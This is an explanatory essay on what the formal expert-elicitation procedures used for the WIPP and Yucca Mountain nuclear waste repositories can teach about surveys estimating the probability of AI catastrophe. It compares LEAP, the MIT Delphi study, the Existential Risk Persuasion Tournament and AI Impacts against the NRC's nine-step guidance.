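# Lessons from formal expert elicitation for nuclear waste repositories for estimating the probability of AI catastrophe

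## Why two nuclear waste repositories needed formal expert judgment

Expert elicitation is a formal, documented procedure for obtaining judgments, usually probabilities, from several experts. Governments use it when they need a number for a decision but cannot measure or calculate it. From the late 1980s, US agencies used it to help predict how two deep stores for radioactive waste would behave over 10,000 years or more: the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) in New Mexico and a proposed repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Researchers and forecasters are now asked for the probability that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe, and they too have no series of past cases to count. The waste programmes left a detailed record of how to collect such probabilities and of the objections that followed.

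### The two sites

A geological repository is a set of tunnels, hundreds of metres underground, where workers place containers of radioactive waste before eventually sealing the tunnels. The rock, helped by the containers, must then keep the waste away from people without any maintenance. Water might corrode the containers and carry dissolved waste to a well, or magma might rise into the tunnels. A drilling crew centuries from now might also bore through the tunnels without knowing they were there.

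WIPP is open and takes transuranic waste, which is debris from the nuclear weapons programme (lab coats, rubber gloves, tools) contaminated with radioactive elements heavier than uranium. The US Department of Energy (DOE) runs it in a salt formation about half a mile below south-eastern New Mexico and expects the shifting salt to entomb the drums. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approved the site on 18 May 1998, and the first shipment followed on 26 March 1999, according to EPA's *Criteria for the Certification and Recertification of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (2010). ABC News' *New Mexico says 2,600 drums of radioactive waste at US lab* (2026) reports that WIPP has received its 15,000th shipment. On 4 December 2026 the state moved to revoke WIPP's hazardous waste permit over deteriorating drums that DOE has left at Los Alamos National Laboratory, but WIPP will keep operating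 while officials draft a new permit.

The repository planned for Yucca Mountain, about 100 miles northwest of Las Vegas, never opened. In 1987 Congress told DOE to study only this site for the country's high-level waste, which is mostly spent fuel from commercial reactors, with some from navy ships and some from making weapons. The plan allowed for 70,000 metric tons. By the end of 2016, commercial plants alone had more than 77,000 tons of spent fuel in temporary storage, according to NRC's *Backgrounder on Licensing Yucca Mountain*.

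DOE applied to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear facilities, for a construction licence in June 2008 and asked to withdraw the application in March 2010. A licensing board refused, the commissioners split evenly on whether to overrule it, and Congress ended the funding. The hearing stopped in September 2011 with about 300 admitted objections unresolved. After a court ordered the review to resume, the NRC's technical staff finished it in January 2015 and found that the application met the requirements except for certain land and water rights that DOE had not secured. The NRC cannot decide whether to grant the licence until the hearing finishes, and the hearing remains suspended, according to the NRC's *High-Level Waste Disposal*.

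By late 2026 political support for Yucca Mountain had weakened further. *Leaked document reveals White House nuclear waste plan* (Northey and Camacho, 2026) reported that the administration wants to store waste in willing states, and *Nevada senators re-up Yucca Mountain repeal* (Portuondo, 2026) reported that Nevada's senators would introduce a bill to block the site permanently. No country has a permanent repository for commercial spent fuel (Congressional Research Service, *Nuclear Waste Storage Sites in the United States*, 2026). By September 2025 the federal government had paid reactor owners $12.2 billion because of the American delay.

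### A limit that reaches past any experiment

Both sites had to meet a numerical limit over a very long period. At WIPP, the EPA defines the limit in terms of probability. Over the 10,000 years after the last waste goes in, releases of radioactive substances must have less than one chance in ten of exceeding specified quantities, and less than one in 1,000 of exceeding ten times those quantities.

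The EPA's first standard for Yucca Mountain limited the radiation dose that a person living nearby could receive from the repository to 15 millirem a year for 10,000 years. (Americans receive roughly 300 millirem a year from natural sources.) The National Academy of Sciences had advised in 1995 that the assessment should run to the time of greatest risk, within the period when the geology stays stable, which is about a million years at Yucca Mountain. In 2004 a federal court struck down the 10,000-year cut-off because it departed from that advice. The EPA then added a limit of 100 millirem a year for the period from 10,000 to one million years. NRC's *Knowledge Management Roadmap of the Regulatory Development and Safety Review* describes this history.

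Nobody can run a test for 10,000 years. The NRC's repository regulation stated that proof over such periods "is not to be had in the ordinary sense of the word" and required "reasonable assurance" instead. Kotra, Lee and colleagues (1996) quote this passage in *Branch Technical Position on the Use of Expert Elicitation* (NUREG-1563), the NRC staff's guidance on elicitation, and also list practical obstacles. Collecting enough data to describe the rock thoroughly might cost too much. It might also damage the properties that were supposed to hold the waste in, and so disqualify the site.

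The earth sciences rarely have enough past cases to calculate a frequency, as an insurer would. *The Quality of Experts' Probabilities Obtained Through Formal Elicitation Techniques* (Winkler, Hora and Baca, 1992) gives this as the basic reason for asking experts, because the scales of time and space are too large to collect the necessary data. Laboratory work helps only partly. A chemist can measure how much of a transuranic element dissolves in a flask of brine, but a repository contains many small environments with different chemistry, and someone has to judge how well the laboratory result applies to them.

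### From uncertain inputs to one number

A performance assessment is a computer model that estimates a repository's releases or doses over the regulatory period. Analysts start by listing what could happen, from slow corrosion in an undisturbed mountain to an earthquake or an eruption. For each case they link models of separate processes, so that rainfall determines how much water seeps down, seepage affects how quickly the containers corrode, and corrosion determines when waste starts to move towards a well. Many inputs are uncertain, so the analysts give each of these a probability distribution. The computer draws one value from each distribution, runs the linked models over the whole regulatory period, records the result, and repeats this many times with new draws.

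The output is a spread of possible futures. For WIPP the analysts work out how often the simulated releases exceed the permitted quantities. For Yucca Mountain they weight each case by its probability and add up the doses:

expected dose in a given year = p₁D₁ + p₂D₂ + p₃D₃ + …

Here p is the probability of a case and D is the average dose it would produce in that year. An invented example shows how much the result can depend on a single expert judgment. Suppose an eruption has a 1 in 100 chance of having happened by a certain year, and would then give a neighbour 600 millirem. It adds 6 millirem to the total, well below the limit of 15. If the experts had put the chance at 3 in 100, the eruption would add 18 millirem, enough by itself to make the repository fail.

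An event's probability could also determine whether it was counted at all. The NRC classed an event as unlikely if its chance of occurring within 10,000 years was below one in ten but at least one in 10,000. DOE could leave unlikely events out of its separate calculations on groundwater protection and human intrusion, and could leave events with a chance below one in 10,000 out of the assessment entirely.

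Experts supply subjective probabilities, which express how strongly a person believes something given what that person knows, not how often an event occurs in a series of trials. Two competent geologists can assign different probabilities to the same event without either having made an arithmetical mistake. Winkler's group saw a practical advantage in subjective probabilities, because a probability can go into the sum above and a qualitative opinion such as "fairly unlikely" cannot.

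Risk analysts also separate two sources of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and evidence could reduce it. For example, a few boreholes give a poor estimate of a rock layer's permeability, and drilling more would improve it. Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance in the process itself and would remain even with more evidence. A geologist who knew exactly how often large earthquakes strike a region still could not predict the year of the next one.

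The two often sit inside a single estimate. If events of some kind occur at random at an average rate of λ per year, the probability of at least one in T years is

P = 1 − e^(−λT)

With λ at one in 100 million per year and T at 10,000 years, P is about one in 10,000, the threshold for ignoring an event. That chance would remain even if λ were known exactly, so it is aleatory. But nobody knows λ, and if one expert puts it at one in 100 million per year and another at one in ten million, their values of P differ tenfold. Their disagreement is epistemic, and an elicitation mostly collects this type of uncertainty.

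### Judgment, elicitation and peer review

Kotra and her colleagues defined their terms carefully because DOE had been using expert opinion in several ways at once. They used "expert judgment" to mean information that a technical expert provides based on opinion or reasoned belief. Scientists rely on it throughout their work, usually without saying so. For example, a hydrologist uses it when choosing one equation over another to describe seepage.

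Expert elicitation makes the judgment explicit. It normally involves people in three roles. Subject-matter experts provide the probabilities. A normative expert, trained in probability and the psychology of judgment, teaches them to express their beliefs as probabilities and interviews them. A generalist, who knows how the answers will be used in the wider risk assessment, makes sure the questions produce usable answers. In a study of future climate, for instance, a performance assessment specialist could do this. The normative experts and generalists together form the elicitation team. Kotra and colleagues wanted agencies to choose this team as carefully as the subject-matter experts, since whoever frames the questions can influence the answers.

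Elicited judgments help to produce a scientific position where there was none, while peer reviewers assess the soundness of one that somebody has already proposed. The NRC staff expected DOE to document its elicitations well enough for peer reviewers to examine them.

None of this made elicitation a substitute for fieldwork. The NRC staff thought DOE should consider a formal elicitation when at least one of four conditions held:

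- data were not reasonably obtainable, or the analysis was not practical
- uncertainties were large and mattered to compliance
- more than one conceptual model fitted the data
- somebody had to judge whether a deliberately pessimistic assumption was pessimistic enough

The future climate at Yucca Mountain raised all of these issues. Climate models could not project the weather of one small region over such periods, several competing methods were available, and the published bounds on future climate were open to interpretation. The region had alternated between wet and arid conditions in the recent geological past, and the resulting changes in how much water entered the mountain could dominate the repository's predicted performance.

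### From reactor accidents to nine steps

The method came from nuclear power. In 1975 the NRC completed its first study of the probability and consequences of severe reactor accidents, and in the mid-1980s it began a successor, NUREG-1150, covering five American plants. The analysts had little or no operating experience to draw on for parts of that study, so they adopted a formal protocol for eliciting expert judgments. After outside reviewers criticised the first draft, the team made the process more rigorous and divided it into nine steps. The experts met once to hear the issues, studied them for about eight weeks, and met again to present their own analyses. The final report appeared in 1990.

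In the same years, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body, each used experts to estimate seismic hazard at reactor sites in the eastern United States. They worked from essentially the same data but got significantly different results. A later comparison traced the difference mainly to how the two groups had combined their experts' answers.

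Waste specialists had meanwhile begun to adapt the approach. Bonano, in *Elicitation and use of expert judgment in performance assessment*, a 1990 report that Sandia National Laboratories prepared for the NRC, set out criteria for deciding when to formalise judgment about a repository. The NRC had its own reason to want rules. Its staff had complained in 1989 that DOE's plan for Yucca Mountain leaned too heavily on expert judgment in place of data, and it later found fault with how DOE had conducted two specific elicitations and used their results. The NRC's research contractor ran a trial elicitation on climate in 1992–93, and NUREG-1563 followed in November 1996. Its nine steps are:

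1. Objectives: the organisers define what they need to know and how they will use the answers.
2. Selection: they recruit the elicitation team, which then chooses the subject-matter experts against written criteria.
3. Decomposition: the team and the experts break the broad question into simpler ones.
4. Background information: the team gives all the experts the same balanced set of data and papers.
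5. Training: the experts practise stating beliefs as probabilities and learn which biases to expect.
6. Elicitation: the team interviews each expert in private and records both answers and reasons.
7. Feedback: each expert reviews the results of the interview and may revise them, with reasons.
8. Aggregation: the team may combine the answers, but it preserves every individual one.
9. Documentation: the team records who did what and why, in enough detail for an outsider to follow.

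The steps need not follow a strict order. Experts chosen in step 2 can help to rewrite the question or suggest further reading, and Kotra and colleagues expected several steps to run at once. They also wanted DOE to re-examine an elicitation whenever new data might change the answers. DOE did not have to follow the guidance. The NRC could still reject conclusions reached through a sound procedure, but a flawed procedure would certainly count against the conclusions it produced.

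By the end of the 1990s, both projects had consulted expert panels on a wide range of questions. For WIPP, experts assessed how future societies might disturb the waste, what markers might warn them away, and how readily transuranic elements would dissolve in the brine. For Yucca Mountain, besides the NRC's climate exercise, DOE convened panels on how often rising magma would cut through the repository, how strongly earthquakes would shake it, how water would move through the rock above and below it, and how quickly the metal waste packages would corrode.

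## How probabilities of AI catastrophe are elicited today

Research groups run the main exercises that estimate the probability of AI catastrophe, and they collect most of the answers through online questionnaires. The definition of catastrophe varies by exercise and may be the death of a tenth of humanity, a loss of $100 billion or the worldwide collapse of democracy.

### A monthly panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year series of monthly surveys of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (generalists with an accurate record on short-term questions). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project's first report, counts computer scientists, economists and technologists as experts.

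Wave 9 ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Its main question was about a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of humanity, or over 800 million people, within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median forecast for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks.

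The median expert put the chance of catastrophe in the slow world at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100, and in the rapid world at 1%, 5% and 10%. The institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which fits 2050 and 2100, but the 2030 estimate is more than twelve times as high.

Respondents also explained their answers in writing. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to count as a catastrophe, because some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first.

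The institute also asked about a catastrophe of the same size from any cause, and the median expert put its probability at 15% by 2100 in the rapid world. It then calculated AI's share of the total risk for each respondent. The median share was about two-thirds in the rapid world and 30% in the slow one. Some respondents who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without AI is hard to imagine. That reasoning makes the definition hard to apply, because two experts might foresee the same war, with AI helping to choose the targets, and disagree about whether AI directly caused the deaths.

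Wave 9 also covered a far smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert put its probability at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70% and the median member of the public at 35%. Assuming it happens, experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that it would come by 2035 and a 25% chance by 2031. They most often expected it to start with AI errors in critical infrastructure or with cyberattacks.

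The Forecasting Research Institute applies the wording of its questions literally. One question asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute ruled that this did not count because Anthropic had already released them. It was less careful at the launch in 2025, when it misleadingly presented a question that asked panellists to predict a judgment the panel would later make. Discussion under the institute's post *Introducing LEAP* records the error, which the institute then corrected in the post and the report.

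### Three anonymous rounds

In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran one from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in three rounds between September and November 2025, and reported it in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The researchers invited 826 people from a database of specialists and from participants' nominations, and 163 (20%) took part. Others volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. In all, 272 experts from 37 countries took part, and 214 finished all three rounds.

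The team used an existing catalogue of 24 risk areas, from discrimination to weapons. Experts rated only the areas they said they knew, so the number of raters varied, with 34 for environmental harm and 163 for the lack of transparency in AI systems. For each area, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this once assuming that nobody adds AI-specific safeguards ("business as usual") and once assuming pragmatic, cost-effective ones.

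An outcome can qualify for the top level, catastrophic, through any of ten kinds of harm. Qualifying outcomes include more than one million deaths, a financial loss of $100 billion or more, a power failure across several countries, a total surveillance state and the global collapse of democracy.

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 areas got an average probability of at least 10%. AI systems with dangerous capabilities had the highest average, at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21% and the concentration of power at 18%. With pragmatic safeguards, the averages for the first two fell to 12%, but no area's fell below 5%.

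The financial threshold may explain some of this. The team set it at $10 billion in a trial run, then raised it to $100 billion because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. The change left a gap in the scale, so a $50 billion loss fits no level. An expert could still reach $100 billion by adding up ordinary losses over five years. According to the figures LEAP uses, victims reported nearly $21 billion of cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. At that rate the five-year total would pass $100 billion without a new disaster, although AI would account for only part of it. One panellist, rating discrimination, wrote that safeguards would struggle to keep the cost under $20 billion a year. An expert who pictured a single catastrophe was answering a different question from one who added up ordinary losses. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that panellists may have focused on whichever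 kind of harm was easiest to quantify.

Nor do the 18 results add up to one probability of catastrophe. If each area had exactly a 10% chance and all were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

If instead the other catastrophes happened only when the most likely one did, the answer would be about 21.5%. The team did not ask for this joint probability, and warns that the outcomes are probably correlated.

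Saeri and colleagues call 10% a descriptive reference level and note that small changes to the harm scale could push an area across it. Their public summary on MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* goes further, saying that most established frameworks for governing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable. But those frameworks are hardly meant for an expert's 10% estimate of catastrophe from accumulated fraud.

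### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a more elaborate exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. It brought together 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and half specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biological risks and other subjects. Two analysts classified the applicants by their publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. The tournament had 59 questions and four stages. Participants forecast alone in the first stage, then worked in teams, revising their forecasts and writing down their arguments.

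Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to award a prize, so for questions about dates after 2030 the institute asked participants for their own probability and a prediction of what the other experts and superforecasters would say. It paid bonuses to people who predicted the others' answers accurately and wrote persuasive arguments. The people who predicted the others best also gave lower probabilities of catastrophe. This is weak evidence that the lower probabilities are right, because the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, who belong to a small community and often talk to one another.

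The tournament used the same definition of catastrophe as LEAP, the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. It defined extinction as a fall in the human population to below 5,000. Its median forecasts for 2100 were:

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
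| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |

The experts in the first two rows are about 30 AI specialists. The last two rows include nuclear war and pandemics, so the 6% and 20% are not estimates of the danger from AI alone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* puts these two rows at the top of its findings. Writers also confuse which group gave a number. Saeri and colleagues cite the tournament's forecasters as giving roughly a 3% chance of extinction from AI, but that was the specialists' estimate, and the superforecasters' was about an eighth as high.

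Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither of the two groups materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share good arguments. They consider this puzzling if the participants were weighing evidence methodically. It is less puzzling if people look for confirmation of what they already think, especially when nobody will ever be able to prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI fitted the second account, since they made extreme forecasts for the long term but not the short term, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

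The format may also have been at fault. Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement complained about slow exchanges of written comments, teams of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and feedback that arrived after they had forgotten the question. Half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. This kind of debate failed to close the gap in the tournament, but a better-run one might do more.

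Later work has not settled who was right. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, forecasters' short-run accuracy did not correlate with their beliefs about existential risk. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* found that little of the disagreement came from anything participants could check by 2030.

### Surveys of AI researchers

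Surveys of people who publish research on machine learning are older and simpler, typically consisting of one questionnaire with no debate or second round. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports an early example, which mainly asked when AI would reach particular milestones. The paper questions whether its respondents can forecast well, because experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation in a long-term study of political forecasting. It argues for asking AI researchers anyway because technical progress has often been regular over long periods, and an average of many people's predictions is usually more accurate than a randomly chosen individual's.

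Later surveys asked directly about disaster. In 2022, AI Impacts, a research project, surveyed researchers, and 17% of those invited replied. One question asked for the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", with no date specified. The median answer was 5%. Another version specified a mechanism, humans' inability to control advanced AI, and its median answer was 10%, even though this narrower event cannot be more probable. Different respondents answered the two versions, so individuals did not necessarily contradict themselves.

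### Why the figures do not line up

| Exercise | What counts | Deadline | Assumed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP Wave 9, catastrophe | AI causes the death of over 10% of humanity within five years | 2030, 2050 or 2100 | Slow or rapid progress by 2030 |
| LEAP Wave 9, harm event | AI kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 2050 | None |
| MIT Delphi study | Over one million deaths, a $100 billion loss or comparable harm from one risk area | 2030 | With or without pragmatic safeguards |
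| Persuasion Tournament, catastrophe | AI causes the death of over 10% of humanity within five years | 2030, 2050 or 2100 | None |
| Persuasion Tournament, extinction | AI reduces humanity to under 5,000 people | 2030, 2050 or 2100 | None |
| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | None | None |

The closest match is between the tournament and LEAP, which share an event and a set of deadlines. The tournament's AI specialists gave 12% by 2100, and LEAP's experts gave 2% or 10%. It would be a mistake to conclude that experts have become less worried. The tournament's figure is for the future as a whole, and each of LEAP's is for one version of it. To get a single probability from LEAP one would need to weight the two worlds:

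P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | slow) × P(slow) + P(catastrophe | rapid) × P(rapid)

As an invented example, suppose these were the only two possibilities. The total would be 4% if the rapid world had a 25% chance and 8% if it had a 75% chance. In reality, most futures probably lie between the two worlds, which makes the calculation even harder.

Adding a condition to the question can change the estimates a lot. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters who replied raised their median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% when told to assume that AI able to replace human labour would exist by 2070. The experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The date of the tournament also matters, because the forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT.

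MIT's figures look much higher than LEAP's, as one would expect when the threshold is one million deaths instead of 800 million. More surprisingly, one of them is also higher than LEAP's figure for a much smaller event, one that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion. LEAP's experts gave a median of 62% to such an event by 2050 and one chance in four that it comes by 2031. Multiplying these medians gives roughly 16% by 2031. MIT's panel gave 21.5% to a catastrophe by 2030 from dangerous capabilities alone, for which one threshold is a million deaths. MIT's experts may have been more worried, and MIT's researchers warn that this may be true of people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk. But MIT also counted harms that LEAP left out, such as the loss of privacy or democracy, and asked about accumulated harm, while LEAP asked about an event.

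LEAP reports the median of its panel's answers and MIT reports the mean, which a few very high answers can pull upwards. If nine people answer 1% and a tenth answers 91%, the median is 1% and the mean is 10%.

Estimates of the same event's probability can vary greatly with how the question is asked. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, the median probability of human extinction was 5% among people who answered in percentages and 1 in 15 million among people who answered in odds after seeing examples of very rare events. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute expected a smaller effect on experts and superforecasters but acknowledged that there was very little research on how people forecast low probabilities.

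### The nine steps

Of the nine steps in the NRC's guidance, these exercises are weakest on the middle ones, where the waste programmes spent much of their effort.

The AI exercises follow the NRC's first two steps fairly well. Each had a stated purpose (step 1), MIT's team screened entrants against written criteria, and the tournament had a procedure for deciding who was an expert (step 2). But the NRC also wanted organisers to decide how they would use the answers. At WIPP, an analyst could say which input to the performance assessment a probability would supply. MIT's team wanted a ranking of risks, and LEAP tracks opinion over time, so neither had to ask for numbers in the form a later calculation needed.

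In its decomposition (step 3), MIT divided AI risk into 24 areas, but the areas overlap. For example, using AI to make a biological weapon could fall under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities", so nobody could combine the areas into a total. LEAP's slow and rapid scenarios are easier to combine, given a probability for each.

For background information (step 4), MIT's panellists got definitions and the harm scale, and later one another's comments. The tournament's organisers supplied shared reading that included seven earlier estimates of the risk from AI, four of them exactly 5%. A list of other people's estimates is hardly balanced background, and it may pull a hesitant expert towards the most common figure.

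MIT's procedure had no training in probability (step 5) and no private interview (step 6). Six people talked through the questionnaire aloud in a trial run, but the 272 respondents answered online. The tournament and LEAP also collected forecasts and reasons in writing. Written answers take less work to collect than interviews, and interviewing 272 people about as many as 24 risks each would probably have been impractical for MIT.

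The Delphi study and the tournament did the most on feedback (step 7). MIT's panellists could revise their answers after seeing charts of everyone's ratings, the comments behind them and an AI-written summary of those comments. Wave 9 of LEAP was a single survey. All the organisers combined the answers (step 8) and published long accounts of their methods (step 9), and MIT's team also put its data online.

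Without interviews, ambiguous questions and inconsistent answers went uncorrected. One MIT panellist asked in a comment whether "harm" meant every death linked to an AI system or only the deaths beyond those that the alternative without AI would have caused. The two readings could give very different probabilities, and the panel's average mixes them. A participant in the tournament recalled people who gave an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible because the longer period includes the shorter one. A normative expert interviewing them would have caught that at once.

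## Defining the question and breaking it into parts

Before approaching any experts about Yucca Mountain, DOE had to decide whether an issue needed an elicitation and then turn it into questions a specialist could answer. Today's AI exercises involve little of either task. Participants mostly estimate the probability of the final outcome directly.

### When to ask experts

The NRC staff advised DOE only to consider an elicitation when one of their four conditions applied, such as missing data or rival conceptual models. DOE's other options were to collect more data, do more theoretical analysis, or change its safety case so that the question mattered less. Kotra and colleagues set no precise criteria for choosing among these options but expected cost and timing to be major factors. An elicitation might cost more than a field study and still be worth doing because it would finish sooner.

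The least obvious condition is that an assumption must be pessimistic enough. Suppose engineers assume that twice as much water seeps into the tunnels as today, and the repository still meets the limit. They can stop studying seepage only if a wetter climate could not more than double it, which someone has to judge.

Under the guidance, DOE could not use elicitation as a substitute for data that were "reasonably available or obtainable". It had to record why it had used judgments instead of measurements, and to consider whether an elicitation might add more uncertainty to the safety case than measurements would.

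An AI catastrophe easily meets the conditions, since nobody can run the experiment and specialists hold very different models of what would happen. The rule about obtainable data is harder to apply, because a question like "will AI cause a catastrophe by 2100?" includes both parts that researchers could measure and parts they could not. They can measure whether an AI system helps a novice write malware by giving the system to one group and withholding it from another (an "uplift study"), but they cannot measure how governments would respond to a resulting attack.

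Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, draw on a workshop of 22 specialists and describe elicitation as partly a way to compensate for weak tests of AI systems. They warn that relying on it too much shifts the burden onto subjective judgment. But Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, point out that uplift studies, one kind of better test, take a lot of work and soon go out of date because each covers a particular AI model. Under the NRC's rule, that would be a legitimate reason to ask experts, provided the organisers wrote it down. The organisers could make this argument only about a specific part of the question, however, so they would have to split the question first.

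### From a volcano to a formula

The 1996 volcanic study for Yucca Mountain shows how to define a question for experts. DOE wanted to know whether a volcano would disrupt the repository, and hired consultants to put the question to ten experts on volcanism. *Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (Coppersmith and Perman, 1996) begins by defining the terms. "Disruption" meant that magma physically entered the repository. A "volcanic event" could be an eruption or magma that solidified underground without reaching the surface. "Probability" meant an annual frequency, and the experts were to consider the next 10,000 years. They did not have to estimate how much waste an eruption would throw out or how far the ash would travel, which were questions for the performance assessment.

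They wanted to estimate the annual frequency of intersection, which is the expected number of times per year that rising magma cuts through the repository. For a rare event, this is almost the same as the probability of at least one intersection in a year, and it is easier to calculate.

Magma near Yucca Mountain rises in dikes, which are thin, steep sheets that can run for several kilometres. An event centred outside the repository can therefore still cut through it. This splits the problem into two questions that a geologist can think about separately. How often do volcanic events happen at each place? If one happened there, would its dike reach the repository? The formula that joins them is

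ν(t) = ∬ λ(x, y, t) · P(x, y) dx dy

where

- ν(t) is the annual frequency of intersection at time t
- x and y are the map coordinates of a possible volcanic event, and the integral covers the whole region of interest
- λ(x, y, t) is the rate density, the expected number of events per year per square kilometre at that point
- P(x, y) is the conditional probability that an event at that point sends a dike through the repository

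In practice the analysts laid a grid of 1 km squares over the region. They multiplied the two quantities in each square and added up the results:

ν ≈ λ₁P₁ + λ₂P₂ + λ₃P₃ + …

Each square has an area of one square kilometre, so the area drops out.

An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose geologists count 5 volcanic events in the past 1 million years across a region of 1,000 square kilometres, and think that the next event is equally likely to happen anywhere in it. Suppose also that any event within an "effective target" of 5 square kilometres would hit the repository, and that no event outside it would. (A circular repository with a radius of 1 km, and dikes that reach a quarter of a kilometre, would make a target of about this size.) Then

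ν = (events ÷ years) × (target area ÷ region area)

ν = (5 ÷ 1,000,000) × (5 ÷ 1,000) = 2.5 × 10⁻⁸

or 2.5 in 100 million per year. Over 10,000 years that is about 1 chance in 4,000, which is above the level of 1 in 10,000 at which DOE could ignore an event.

The example treats every event as a hit or a miss, but the panel considered longer dikes, which might or might not reach the repository. Each expert supplied probability distributions for a dike's length and compass direction. For each square, the computer then calculated P, the probability that a dike starting there would point toward the repository and be long enough to reach it. If 10% of dikes from a square point the right way, and 30% of those are long enough, P is 3%. If 200 squares outside the target each had a P of 3%, they would add 3 in 100 million to the example's total, more than doubling it.

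In the real study too, the definition of an "event" alone changed the answer by a factor of about 2.6. The mean frequency was 5.7 in a billion per year when the analysts treated each event as a point, as most earlier studies had, and 15 in a billion, the panel's final figure, when they treated it as a dike.

### Putting rival models on one tree

The experts were uncertain about most of the inputs. For example, an expert might be unsure whether to count eruptions over the past 1 million years or the past 5 million, or whether several cones of lava came from one event or three. The analysts represented this uncertainty with logic trees, which are branching diagrams of alternative models and parameter values, with each branch weighted by an expert's probability. The branches at each fork must cover all the options without overlapping, so their weights add up to one. The expert sets each weight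 assuming that the earlier choices along that path are correct.

Coppersmith and Perman give a small example with three forks and an effective target of 10 square kilometres. The first fork is the period over which to count events, either 3.2 million years (weight 0.8) or 10 million (0.2). The second is the size of the region, either 10,000 square kilometres (0.6) or 5,000 (0.4). The third is whether the larger volcanic centres each represent one event or several, with equal weights. Multiplying the weights along a path gives its probability, and the formula above gives the frequency for that path.

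| Period (million years) | Region (square km) | Larger centres | Probability of path | Intersections per billion years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 10,000 | Several events | 0.24 | 4.0 |
| 3.2 | 10,000 | One event | 0.24 | 3.8 |
| 3.2 | 5,000 | Several events | 0.16 | 6.9 |
| 3.2 | 5,000 | One event | 0.16 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 10,000 | Several events | 0.06 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 10,000 | One event | 0.06 | 1.5 |
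| 10 | 5,000 | Several events | 0.04 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 5,000 | One event | 0.04 | 2.4 |

Multiplying each frequency by its probability and adding the results gives a mean of 4.4 per billion years. The table also shows a 32% chance that the true frequency is above 6 per billion years and a 20% chance that it is below 3.5. This spread is epistemic because it comes from not knowing which model is right. The aleatory uncertainty, about whether magma happens to rise in a given year, is already included in the frequency.

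Kotra and colleagues recommended that a panel agree on one way to break up a problem, because otherwise nobody can compare the experts' views on each part. The volcanic team instead let its ten experts build separate trees, which had thousands of branches, and then translated them all into a common layout. Sometimes this meant reversing the order of the forks. Bruce Crowe, for example, had first weighed two ways of drawing volcanic zones and then chosen time periods for each. The analysts used Bayes' theorem, the rule for reversing conditional probabilities, to put the time period first without changing what Crowe believed.

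### What drove the uncertainty

Once the question was a calculation, the analysts could work out how much each part contributed to the spread of the results. Coppersmith and Perman report that differences between the ten experts accounted for only about a third of the total variance. The rest came from each expert's own uncertainty, which they broke down further:

| Source of the experts' own uncertainty | Approximate share |
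|---|---|
| Estimating the rate from few events | 40% |
| Choice of spatial model | 14% |
| Parameter values within the spatial models | 13% |
| Number of events at each volcanic centre | 11% |

The remainder came from smaller sources, such as the choice of time period and the length of the dikes.

The largest share of the uncertainty is statistical. Even an expert who knows exactly how many events have happened can estimate the underlying rate only poorly if there were few of them. If the true average were 5 events per million years, about a quarter of million-year periods would still contain two or fewer events or eight or more. Further study of the known volcanoes might improve the event counts, but it could not add eruptions to the record.

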